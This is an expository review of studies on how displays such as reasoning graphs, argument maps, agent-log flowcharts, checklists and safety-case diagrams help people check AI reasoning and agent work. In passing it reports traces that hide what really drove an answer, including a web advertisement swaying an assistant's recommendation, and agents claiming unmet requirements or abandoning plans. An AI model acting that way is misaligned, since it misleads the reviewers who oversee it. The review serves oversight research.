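The instructions for the conversion can hide weaknesses in an argument. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), the prompt has the model leave out any dependency to which it would give a confidence below 0.3. This keeps the graph tidy, but the reviewer may need to see a barely supported inference. In a preliminary study for *GRAPHIONALE* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues used a prompt that let the model add implied premises where an argument needed them to be complete. The model could then fill a gap that a reviewer should have noticed. Extra arrows can mislead too. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a link as an error if it skips an intermediate step. An arrow from step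 1 to step 5 of the tile example would be such an error, because the area depends on the width in inches only through the width in feet.

Information lost by shortening the text is harder to notice. The label "Length: 12 ft" leaves out the words "I think", which might have prompted a reviewer to check the figure. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real trace about baseball statistics in which the model first wrote that it wasn't sure of a figure and later treated it as established. A reader of short labels could easily miss that change.

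The last stage is drawing the graph, which is difficult for long traces. Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 steps per problem from a mathematics competition. Steps in their graphs had between 1.3 and 2 incoming links on average, so a complete drawing of a trace that long would have roughly 600 to 900 arrows, and the designer would have to hide most of them at any one time.

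Even a perfect conversion to a graph leaves out any step missing from the source text, which may be only a summary of the trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues report that in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed only a summary, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the trace itself.

Despite these risks, an accurate graph could make two checks easier. A reviewer checking step 5 could follow its incoming arrows back to both of its premises, an arrangement consistent with Larkin and Simon's theory. Mukherjee and colleagues found that language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked each step against its premises alone, though this shows a benefit only for machines. A graph could also show whether a mistake affects the conclusion. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models did not use most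 of their faulty steps to derive the final answer, often because they corrected themselves soon afterward. A reviewer could see in a graph that such a mistake is harmless because no path leads from it to the conclusion, instead of having to remember the mistake and watch for the correction, as in prose.

### Students checking school mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a graph helps people find mistakes in step-by-step solutions. They recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and excluded four whose average time per item was under 20 or over 400 seconds, leaving 125. Each student judged ten solutions to school word problems, each with four to seven steps. There was no time limit, and students had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a missing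 step or a confusion of units.

Each student saw one of four formats:

- Plain text gave the problem, then the steps in order, then the answer.
- Interactive text divided the screen in two. The problem and a short summary of its figures were on the left, and the steps appeared one at a time on the right. Each quantity had the same colour on both sides.
- Pseudo-code had the same divided screen and colours, but each step was a line resembling a computer program.
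- The graph also had the divided screen, the colours and the step-by-step display. Its boxes contained quantities, its arrows represented operations, and explanatory text appeared underneath.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
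| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time.

The verdicts are weak evidence because a student who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90 percent, more than any group averaged. A display that merely made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. With d′ fixed at about 1.2, a change of criterion alone could raise the share of correct verdicts on a set like this one from 74 to 84 percent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set with all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. But each student saw only one sound solution, so each format had only about 30 verdicts from which to estimate false alarms.

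Naming the faulty step is a better test. Someone who rejected everything and picked a step at random would be right between 14 and 25 percent of the time, so suspicion alone can't produce a score of 85 percent. Students with the graph also took no longer than those with plain text, so suspicion doesn't seem to have helped them indirectly by making them search longer. The 19-point gain in naming the step is therefore the study's strongest result, and it suggests that students with the graph really did find more errors.

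The graph itself may not be the main reason students did better with it than with plain text. Students with interactive text, who saw no graph, named the faulty step 13.2 points more often than students with plain text, which is more than two-thirds of the graph's advantage. For verdicts, interactive text had an advantage of 7.1 points over plain text, compared with 12.1 for the graph, and the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. All the interactive formats had the problem beside the solution, a summary and matching colours, and plain text had none of these. Research on split attention and signalling suggests that all three should help, but Zhou and colleagues changed them together, so the experiment can't show which ones did. The graph may also have helped, since a true difference of five points would be easy to miss with about 30 students per format.

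Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for differences among the four formats in verdicts, in naming the faulty step and in time. Three different outcomes would almost never give identical values, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The value is least plausible for time, because the averages differ by less than 7 seconds while individual times typically vary by about 40 seconds. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own statistics and don't depend on the repeated value, but a corrected analysis would make them easier to trust.

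The benefit did not clearly depend on the type of error. The formats did not differ significantly within any of the nine types, which is unsurprising because each student saw one example of each. The task was also easier than reviewing a real trace. Undergraduates checked arithmetic meant for children, in solutions with at most seven steps, and the researchers had labelled the steps before converting them. The study therefore shows how people perform with short, carefully prepared graphs.

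### One argument in two formats

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their system, Graphionale, uses the language model GPT-5.4 to turn a question and an answer into an argument map, a diagram with statements in boxes and arrows showing support or objection. The model then writes a text version from the same map, with headings and bullet points. Both versions contain the same statements, so they are close to informationally equivalent. One difference is that each box shows only a short label, often in three parts such as "left size", "cycles through" and "S, M, L", until the reader points at it to see the full sentence.

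In a preliminary study, ten people tried an earlier version with full sentences in the boxes. They complained that they were rereading the text and that they had to keep dragging the view to see large maps. The later version therefore uses short labels, limits the number of boxes, and lets readers open and close branches.

The main experiment recruited 204 participants online. About half worked on verbal problems, such as finding the order of seven objects from a list of clues or tracking seven objects as people swap them. The others worked on visual puzzles, matrices of shapes like those Cohen and colleagues used. Within each half, some people saw maps and others saw text. Everyone answered 15 questions. For each, they gave an answer, read the explanation and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer, which the researchers had asked the model to justify.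 Participants earned a bonus for correct answers if they did well enough overall.

The table shows how results with the map differed from results with text, in percentage points. A correction means rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one. Appropriate trust is the share of all explanations that people rightly followed or rejected. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other effects that Wang and colleagues report, and none was significant.

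| Measure | Verbal, all | Verbal, hard | Visual, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 | −19.9 | about +11 |
| Under-reliance | about +3 | not reported | +18.6 |
| Corrections | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | −16.5 |

On verbal problems, people with the map followed fewer wrong answers, and there is little sign that they became more suspicious of right ones. They also found the right answer more often after rejecting a wrong one, which suspicion alone wouldn't explain. These results count in favour of the map because the text version was well organised and had the same content, and because two-thirds of the explanations were sound, so someone who rejected everything would have done badly.

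The drop of 19.9 points amounts to only about 0.8 fewer mistakes per person, because each person saw just four hard verbal problems with a wrong explanation. Appropriate trust rose less because it also counts the sound explanations, where the map had no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the map helps only on hard questions, but only one of each person's five easy questions had a wrong explanation, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit on easy questions.

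The map reduced over-reliance more among participants who reported enjoying effortful thinking more. It also increased their under-reliance more, so part of their gain may have come from greater suspicion. When Wang and colleagues split the verbal group in two by this rating, they found no reliable effect among those who enjoy such thinking less. This fits the view that a display that makes checking easier still can't make people do it.

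On visual puzzles, people with the map rejected more right answers, corrected fewer wrong ones and probably followed more wrong ones too. This pattern suggests that they were worse at telling good explanations from bad, because a change in how readily they accepted answers would have increased one kind of mistake and reduced the other. The harm appeared on both easy and hard puzzles.

Their ratings showed the opposite pattern. On seven-point scales, people who used the map for verbal problems were less satisfied than those who used text (by 0.76 points) and found it less usable and more demanding. People who used the map for visual puzzles also found it more demanding, but they were more satisfied (by 0.74 points) and rated it more engaging and more helpful. Nobody used both formats, so these ratings aren't direct preferences. Still, like the neonatal unit and chest X-ray results, they are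 a reason not to choose a format by asking people what they like. One participant working on verbal problems said, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," which suggests that a tool may be unpopular because it exposes mistakes.

#### Did people fail to merge the map with the puzzle?

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm on visual puzzles to cognitive load. They argue that people had to keep the matrix of shapes in mind while working through an abstract map, and had to translate what they saw into statements. This kind of mental merging causes the split-attention effect. Participants' higher ratings of mental demand fit the explanation. They also asked for marks on the images themselves, which would have reduced the need to merge the two.

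But the experiment did not vary the layout. The text was also separate from the matrix, so its readers had to match statements such as "the shapes get darker" with particular panels. More than a quarter of the people who commented on the text version asked for marks on the images as well. Separation can explain why both formats were hard to use. It can explain why the map was worse only if a map is harder than text to merge with a picture, which may be true but was not tested in the study.

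The times don't fit overload very well either. People with the map spent 28.2 seconds per puzzle, and people with text spent 36.7. Nobody was hurrying them, so people who had trouble combining the two sources could have taken longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the map made people feel they understood, so they didn't check. This would explain the short times and high ratings, but then the main effect should be that people follow wrong answers more often. The increase in such over-reliance was not significant, and the clearest harms were that people rejected right answers and failed to correct wrong ones.

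A simpler possibility is that people learned less from the map, so they more often guessed or kept the answer they already had. Those whose first answer was wrong would then reject a correct explanation, and those who noticed a faulty explanation would have less help finding the right panel. The short labels may be part of the reason. A label that gives a shade of grey as a number doesn't much help someone looking at a picture, and the full sentence was hidden until the reader pointed at the box. If so, showing full sentences might remove much of the harm without changing the map.

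Larkin and Simon's account offers another explanation that covers both kinds of problem. The map puts related statements next to each other, which saves the reader from searching for them when checking an ordering problem. It doesn't save the search needed to check a claim about a matrix, because the reader has to compare a statement with a panel and the map leaves them apart.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying where the statements appear (beside the matrix or on the panels they describe) and how they are shown (as connected boxes or as sentences). If merging is the problem, moving the statements onto the panels should help with both formats, but more with the map. If the short labels are the problem, full sentences should help wherever they appear. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to argument maps, not other graphics for visual puzzles.

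The results also come from explanations that a model wrote to justify an answer it had been given, not from recorded reasoning traces. Recorded traces contain false starts, repetitions and corrections, and are often much longer. Maps of them might save readers more work, or might be too large to use.

### Tools for longer traces

Three other tools let people explore a trace as a graph or tree, but their tests did not measure whether the display helps reviewers catch errors. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which arranges a trace by topic and prompts the user to clarify uncertain points. Vis-CoT lets people delete faulty steps or add their own, and the model then continues from the edited trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which flags suspected errors and shows which later steps depend on them.

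| Tool | People | Compared with | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 16 | The trace as editable text | Ratings of control, understanding and confidence |
| Vis-CoT | 24 | Text that people could only accept or regenerate, and an answer without a trace | Accuracy of the final answer, time and ratings |
| ReasonDiag | 16 | Nothing | Ratings of usefulness and ease of use |

People who used Hippo said they could make better sense of the topics in the reasoning (6.44 out of 7, against 5.19 for text). They were working on personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents. These have no right answer, so there were no errors to count. After using Hippo's tree, seven of the 16 people became more cautious about the model's final response and seven became less cautious. Hippo's questions may have been its most useful feature. One person said of the text version, which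 was also editable, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

Vis-CoT raised the accuracy of final answers to school mathematics problems from 74.8 to 91.7 percent, and to planning problems from 68 to 92 percent. The tool let people correct the model, while those with text could only accept its answer or ask for a new one. The gains therefore show that it helps to let people edit a trace. In one example, the model added a farmer's own legs to those of the cows and chickens, and the user deleted the step. People could do the same in a text editor, so a fair test of the graph would give the text group an editor, as the Hippo study did.

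ReasonDiag comes closest to a reviewer's task. Its users looked for errors in two traces, one with 97 steps, and rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But nobody did the task with plain text for comparison, and the researchers did not report how many errors people found.

On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the automatic flags had an average recall of 80 percent and an average precision of 31 percent, so most errors got a flag but about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues argue that a false flag only leads to some extra checking, whereas a missed error may force the user to search the whole trace. This is reasonable if users check every flag, but otherwise the flags could work like the red warnings in the invented restaurant experiment and make people reject more of everything. When the system wrongly flags an early step, it also flags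 later steps that depend on it, which caused 44 percent of the false alarms. A user who follows the arrows back to the first flagged step can dismiss the whole group at once, which would be harder with a list of flagged sentences.

Users also had trouble with large graphs. One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Readers of Green and Petre's wiring diagrams probably had the same problem.

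### Traces that do not reflect what drove the answer

In any format, a trace may also omit the real reasons for the model's answer. Lee and colleagues compared the links between steps in the text with measurements of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model, and found that the two did not match. Patel cites a 2026 study by Basu and Chakraborty in which many steps were "decorative", meaning that the researchers could remove them without changing the answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* therefore treats a reasoning graph as part of the model's output, not as a picture of its hidden reasoning. An arrow from step 4 to step 5 means the written argument goes from one to the other, but readers can easily take it to mean that step 4 caused the model to reach step 5. Suppose an advertisement on a web page leads an assistant to recommend a restaurant,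 but its trace mentions only price and reviews. A reviewer can still check whether the price and reviews support the recommendation, which may be enough to accept or reject it, but can't discover the advertisement's influence from the trace, whether it is shown as text or as a graph.

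## Records of what an AI agent did

A reasoning trace contains only what the model wrote, but part of an action record comes from the software that runs the agent. When the agent opens a web page or edits a file, that software logs the call and its result. A reviewer can compare the agent's account with a log the agent didn't write. The hard part is finding the few entries that matter and noticing when an entry that looks normal is wrong.

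### What an action record contains

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. They divide a record into the plan the agent states beforehand, the log of its tool calls, and the report it writes at the end. The median session had 59 logged actions. On average, agents abandoned about 28 percent of the steps in their plans, so a reviewer can't assume the log follows the plan. The median report had only four claims, and a reviewer who wants to know how the agent reached its result usually has to read the log.

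The records from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser, also include a written explanation of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

Records become harder to review as more agents take part. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems, whose logs often run to hundreds of messages. Two steps that serve the same purpose may be far apart in the log, and a failed step may not matter because a later one made up for it. Developers also have to work out whether the agents followed their plans, because the log doesn't record this. One developer described "constant back-and-forth scrolling" between plans and operations, which is split attention within a single document.

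Branching adds to the problem. An agent may give two parts of a job to sub-agents that work at the same time, or drop a plan halfway and start another. A chronological log can place entries from different branches next to each other and separate entries that belong together.

Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip or give up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too long or contains too much information.

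### A flowchart, cited prose and a checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They began by watching people use the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

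An invented record of such a task shows how a single entry can spoil the result.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: find the ticket prices, find the pass price, compare them over four visits |
| 2 | Opens the ticket page |
| 3 | Adults pay $40, and children under 4 enter free |
| 4 | No price visible for the five-year-old, so uses an estimate of $30 |
| 5 | Opens the membership page, where a family pass costs $300 |
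| 6 | Calculates 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 300 = 140 |
| 7 | Answer: the family saves $140 |

If a five-year-old's ticket really costs $25, the family saves $120. Everything except entry 4 is sound, and the calculation is correct for the numbers it uses.

For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarise a record. Applied to the invented example, they would look roughly like this:

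| Format | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → find pass price → compare over four visits → $140 |
| Cited prose | A day's tickets cost $110 and a pass costs $300, so four visits save $140 (with links to screenshots) |
| Checklist | Ticked requirements: ticket prices, pass price, four visits. Assumption: the five-year-old's ticket costs $30 |

The checklist states that the child's price is an estimate. The first box of the flowchart leaves this out. A reader of the prose could discover it by opening the screenshot behind the $110 and seeing that it shows no child's price.

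Each participant judged nine finished tasks, three in each format. The agent had answered two of the three tasks in each format wrongly and one correctly. Participants could call each answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information to tell. Every format linked to screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full record was always available at the side. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

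| Measure | Flowchart | Cited prose | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Correct verdicts when the agent was right | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Correct verdicts overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Times people went back to the full record | 4 | 2 | 8 |

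People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows which steps the agent took and in what order. It can reveal a missing step. One participant, checking a list of hikes that parents had recommended, saw that the agent had never looked at whether the reviewers had children. But a flowchart does not show how well the agent carried out each step. In the hiking task, the flowchart grouped the agent's searches for reviews of six hikes as one repeated step, and it would have looked the same if the agent had made a mistake about one hike.

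These results are suggestive at best. Each format had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring also differed, because "too little information" counted as a correct verdict for both wrong answers shown with cited prose but for only one of the two shown with each of the other formats. When the agent was wrong, the flowchart and the checklist differed by only six verdicts.

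The checklist also contained information that the flowchart lacked, including assumptions. Several people praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Another person said that only the checklist showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other formats gave an impression of confidence. A flowchart with the same assumptions might do as well as the checklist.

#### A summary cut off from the process

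Several participants found the checklist hard to connect with what the agent had done. One called its context "very torn apart". Cognitive load theory predicts this difficulty, because the reader has to match separate requirements to a sequence of actions shown elsewhere. The long times fit that prediction, but the high accuracy doesn't, unless participants made up for the layout by working longer, which they could do because they had no time limit.

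The separation may have helped by sending people back to the evidence, but this could explain only part of the checklist's advantage over the flowchart. People using the checklist went back eight times in 35 judgements, four more than with the flowchart. Even if each return was on a different task and led to a correct verdict, the four extra returns would account for only four of the checklist's seven extra correct verdicts. The listed assumptions are at least as plausible an explanation. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it varied the content and the tasks along with the format.

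On average, people ranked the checklist first and the flowchart last among the three summaries, so here their preferences agreed with their accuracy. But when asked which display would best help them check an answer, the eight people who responded ranked the original, full record highest on average.

### Linking the checklist to the record

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a remedy for the separation by putting the checklist on the same screen as the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption in the checklist scrolled the record to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this design and four with a close copy of the original display. Half of the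 answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

Verdicts were correct 77 percent of the time with the linked design and 73 percent with the original. The standardised difference was 0.18 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the data are compatible with moderate harm as well as a large benefit.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with either display. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the right answers, of which people rejected two of 24 with the original display and none with the linked one. The linked display therefore did not measurably improve detection of wrong answers, though with so few verdicts even a rise to 75 percent would usually go undetected.

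People who missed an error were more confident with the linked design, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the original. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a tick. In the aquarium example, if the agent had written "$30" without saying it was an estimate, the reviewer might see a tick beside the ticket prices and no assumption listed.

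People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the linked design and 271 with the original, although the interval for this difference also includes zero. Links would be expected to save time in this way, but they can't help a reviewer who follows one to the agent's mistaken statement and finds that it matches the checklist.

The study is a weak test of the split-attention effect because the linked design added requirements, assumptions and explanations as well as links. Some participants found they had too many parts of the screen to keep track of. Many also used the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

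### A diagram for finding failed steps

A diagram did much better in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which presents VibeTrace, a tool for following coding agents. It shows each action as a point in a branching graph, with an icon for the type of action. Points are larger for actions that took longer and red for actions that failed, and their opacity shows how much text the model processed. If the user sends the agent back to an earlier step to try something else, the new attempt branches off there and the old one stays visible. Pointing at an action shows its inputs and results, and clicking it opens the corresponding place in the log.

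Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary terminal log of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace is built on. Across the experiment, every excerpt appeared in both formats.

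People answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76 percent with the log. They took 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the log. They were both more accurate and faster with the diagram, so they can't have traded one for the other. The same questions appeared in both formats, so question difficulty can't explain the difference, though it might in the flowchart study.

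One of the tool's later users had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. Two sub-agents had each examined one technique. In the diagram, he noticed three red points in the second branch and opened them. The first was a harmless limit on web searches, and later searches worked normally. The other two appeared because nobody had given the agent the tool for writing files, so it couldn't save its work. He found the failures by their colour, but he had to read the details to learn which ones mattered.

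### Why the two diagrams fared so differently

Both displays draw an agent's actions as a graph with arrows for their order, much like the graphs of written reasoning, yet one did better than the displays it was compared with and the other did worse. The most important difference is probably what people had to find out. Yan and colleagues asked about events in the record. If the question is where the agent failed and the log contains an error message, the answer is in the log, and a red point makes it quick to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge whether the agent's final result was correct, which nobody in the other experiment had to do. A step such as estimating a price can be wrong without causing an error that the software can register.

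Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show that errors in an agent's code are harder to catch when the code passes its automatic checks. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks missed. In two others, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. People readily noticed the visible failures. But they fixed the defects that the checks missed in only 28 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

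The experiment didn't compare formats, but it suggests a limit to any display that highlights recorded failures. A defect that was never recorded as a failure would not appear as a red point. A reviewer who sees a graph with no red points may then assume nothing went wrong, as people seem to have done when the checks passed.

Visible failures might still make a reviewer more careful about everything else. Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for this, but the effect may be brief. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

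VibeTrace also keeps more detail than the flowchart did, with every action shown as its own point, one click from the log. The flowchart kept only the actions the researchers considered important and grouped repeated ones, so its readers had to open a screenshot or the full record to see what had happened inside a step. Condensing makes a long record readable, but it also removes the small irregularities that could show a reviewer that a step was bad. Clinicians' summaries in the neonatal unit also left things out, but the omissions probably helped there because experts had chosen what to keep. An agent's flowchart will help in the same way only if whoever draws it knows which steps are doubtful.

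The comparisons were also unequal. VibeTrace was compared with a raw terminal log, while the flowchart was compared with two other summaries that the researchers had designed carefully. They never measured the flowchart's accuracy against a raw log, and it might have done better than one. VibeTrace might have done worse than a well-made checklist if people had needed to judge the agent's answers.

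### Other displays for agent records

If performance depends this much on the question people face, other new displays should also work well for looking up events. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an unusually fair comparison with an older display that offered the same categories of information. The new tool divides a record into views, including a feed of activity and a timeline of how long each part took. Eight people used each display to answer 14 or 15 questions about a record, after five minutes of practice and with guidance on where to look.

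*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested a flow diagram combined with a written diagnosis and suggested fixes. It compared this combination with the raw record alone and with the raw record plus an explanation from a general chatbot. Ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failed agent runs, one in each condition.

Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS, a tool for developers of multi-agent systems. It shows each plan as a group of rows in a table, one row per action, with columns for the action's status, the agents involved and their progress. Developers can click a row's progress marks to reach a list of operations, and from there the log. This table is a diagram by Larkin and Simon's definition. Twelve developers had 20 minutes to find failures in a run that gave a wrong answer, once with DiLLS and once with the chronological log.

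| Display | People | Task | With the new display | With the older display or plain record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | Answer questions about recorded events | 95%, 44 s | 76%, 100 s |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Answer questions about recorded events | 93%, 90 s | 80%, 145 s |
| Diagram with diagnosis, developers | 10 | Name the cause of a known failure | 89% | 42% |
| Diagram with diagnosis, non-technical staff | 10 | Name the cause of a known failure | 76% | 18% |
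| DiLLS | 12 | Find failures in a run known to be wrong | 3.67 failures | 2.25 failures |
| Linked checklist | 12 | Judge whether an answer is right | 77% | 73% |

The AgentGUI result supports the idea that arrangement alone can help people find things, because the two displays held the same kinds of information. The evidence is firmer for the gain in speed than for the gain in accuracy, because one person scored only 50 percent with the older display. Without that score, the older display's average accuracy would be about 84 percent.

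Joshi's figures are the most dramatic in the table but provide the least evidence about diagrams. The written diagnosis named the cause of the failure, so people could answer by repeating it. Even the chatbot's explanation, which had no diagram, raised accuracy to 68 percent among developers and 52 percent among the others. Eighteen of the 20 participants praised the diagram, but nobody saw the diagnosis without it. The software behind the diagnosis also miscategorized 6 of 32 failures, so a reviewer who trusts it would sometimes repeat its mistake.

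The DiLLS study had no answer key, so the extra failures people reported may include false alarms. People using DiLLS agreed with each other more than people using the log. All three people who examined a case found 58 percent of the reported failures with DiLLS, compared with 20 percent with the log. They may have been more accurate, or the table may only have drawn their attention to the same places. They were also more confident (4.5 out of 5, against 3.4), but given the linked checklist result, this doesn't prove that they were more accurate.

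#### What the results imply for split attention

DiLLS gives the clearest hint of a split-attention effect in action records. Its advantage over the log was largest for bad plans and for actions the agents had skipped. To notice a skipped action, a reader has to compare the plan with the operations that followed. These may be many pages apart in a log, but in DiLLS they are in neighbouring columns or one click away. A failed operation is visible in one place, and DiLLS helped less with those. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern. However, DiLLS also showed the agents' own judgements of their progress, which the log didn't contain, and these may have helped people find the same failures.

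The VibeTrace result also fits the theory, but can be explained without it. Readers of the terminal log had to keep a question in mind while scrolling, whereas the diagram let readers jump to the relevant entry. Readers might have done nearly as well with an ordinary log that showed failed actions in red. The study didn't test this, so the benefit could come from the colour, the graph or the links between graph and log.

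No study of action records has varied only how far an agent's claims appear from the evidence for them. Displays that link each claim in a report to its evidence would suit such a study.

Results from language models can't fill the gap in evidence about human reviewers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, detailed traces made some AI reviewers reject sound work more often. Labelling each customer review with its restaurant cut the odds of such rejections by about two-thirds, but the experiment included no human reviewers.

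## Audit summaries and safety arguments

An audit summary makes a few claims about a whole AI system, such as that a hospital can safely use it. The reader has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim and notice if any necessary evidence doesn't exist. The evidence is usually in another document, such as a test report or a log, which can split the reader's attention.

The most formal document of this kind is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that standards for railways and cars require one, and that medical devices increasingly need one for certification. Hobbs adds that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write one without confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Readers therefore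 can't assume that a safety case's author looked hard for evidence against the conclusion.

### One audit in four formats

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. An auditor's summary, in prose, might read:

> The assistant is safe enough to sort the clinic's messages. It flags at least 95 percent of urgent messages. In a test, it flagged 196 of 200 (test report, page 12). A nurse reads every message it marks routine, and does so within four hours (March log), so the nurse soon sees the few urgent ones it misses.

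The clinic's patients write in English and Spanish, but page 4 of the test report lists all 200 test messages as English, so nobody knows how many urgent Spanish messages the assistant would miss. The reader can't tell from the summary alone that Spanish messages weren't tested.

A table puts each claim beside its evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant flags at least 95 percent of urgent messages | It flagged 196 of 200 in a test | Test report, page 12 |
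| A nurse reads every routine message within four hours | Reading times for March | March log |

An argument map of the same statements would have arrows from the evidence to the claims and from the claims to the conclusion. A reviewer who had read page 4 could add a box containing "All 200 test messages were in English", with an arrow marking it as an objection to the 95 percent claim.

Engineers use goal structuring notation (GSN) to draw safety cases as diagrams, with a different shape for each part of the argument. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other shapes show the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions it depends on.

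| Element | Shape | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Rectangle | The assistant is safe enough to sort the clinic's messages | |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Patients write in English and Spanish | Main goal |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue that it misses few urgent messages and that a nurse soon sees those | Main goal |
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | It flags at least 95 percent of urgent messages | Strategy |
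| Assumption | Oval | The test messages resemble the clinic's messages | Goal 1 |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Test report: 196 of 200 flagged | Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | A nurse reads every routine message within four hours | Strategy |
| Solution 2 | Circle | March log | Goal 2 |

Larkin and Simon's account suggests that the table and the two diagrams should make missing evidence easier to find. If the auditor had no log of the nurse's reading times, the table would have an empty cell and Goal 2 would have no circle below it. In prose, a sentence without a source looks much like the sentences around it, and the reader may have to search the whole text because the evidence could be anywhere in it.

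The missing Spanish messages are a harder case because the 95 percent claim has evidence. Only the GSN version includes the clinic's languages and the assumption about the test, which together give the reader a reason to doubt the claim. The auditor could have added both facts to the prose, but GSN has a place for assumptions, which may prompt the auditor to write them down. If the auditor leaves them out, a circle under the goal may reassure the reader in the same way as a green tick in an agent's checklist.

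GSN also takes some learning. Its arrows run from a claim down to its evidence, the opposite direction from those in the argument map. The diagram uses eight elements for an argument that takes three sentences in prose, and a full safety case is far larger. Once a diagram spans several pages, related elements may no longer be close together.

### Tables and graphs of security risks

A security risk assessment has much in common with an audit summary. It links threats to the weaknesses they could exploit, the harm they could do and the controls meant to prevent it. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, compares two ways of presenting such an assessment. One is a table based on a template from an American standard, and the other is a diagram in CORAS, a notation that represents threats, weaknesses and other elements as icons joined by arrows.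 The designers of CORAS drew the diagrams, and the researchers checked with them that the table and the diagram matched as closely as the notations allowed.

Students had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a certain incident could harm. Many questions had several correct answers, so the researchers measured how correct (precision) and how complete (recall) each student's answers were. In the first study, 69 students each used one format. In the second, 83 students used both, with a different scenario for each format.

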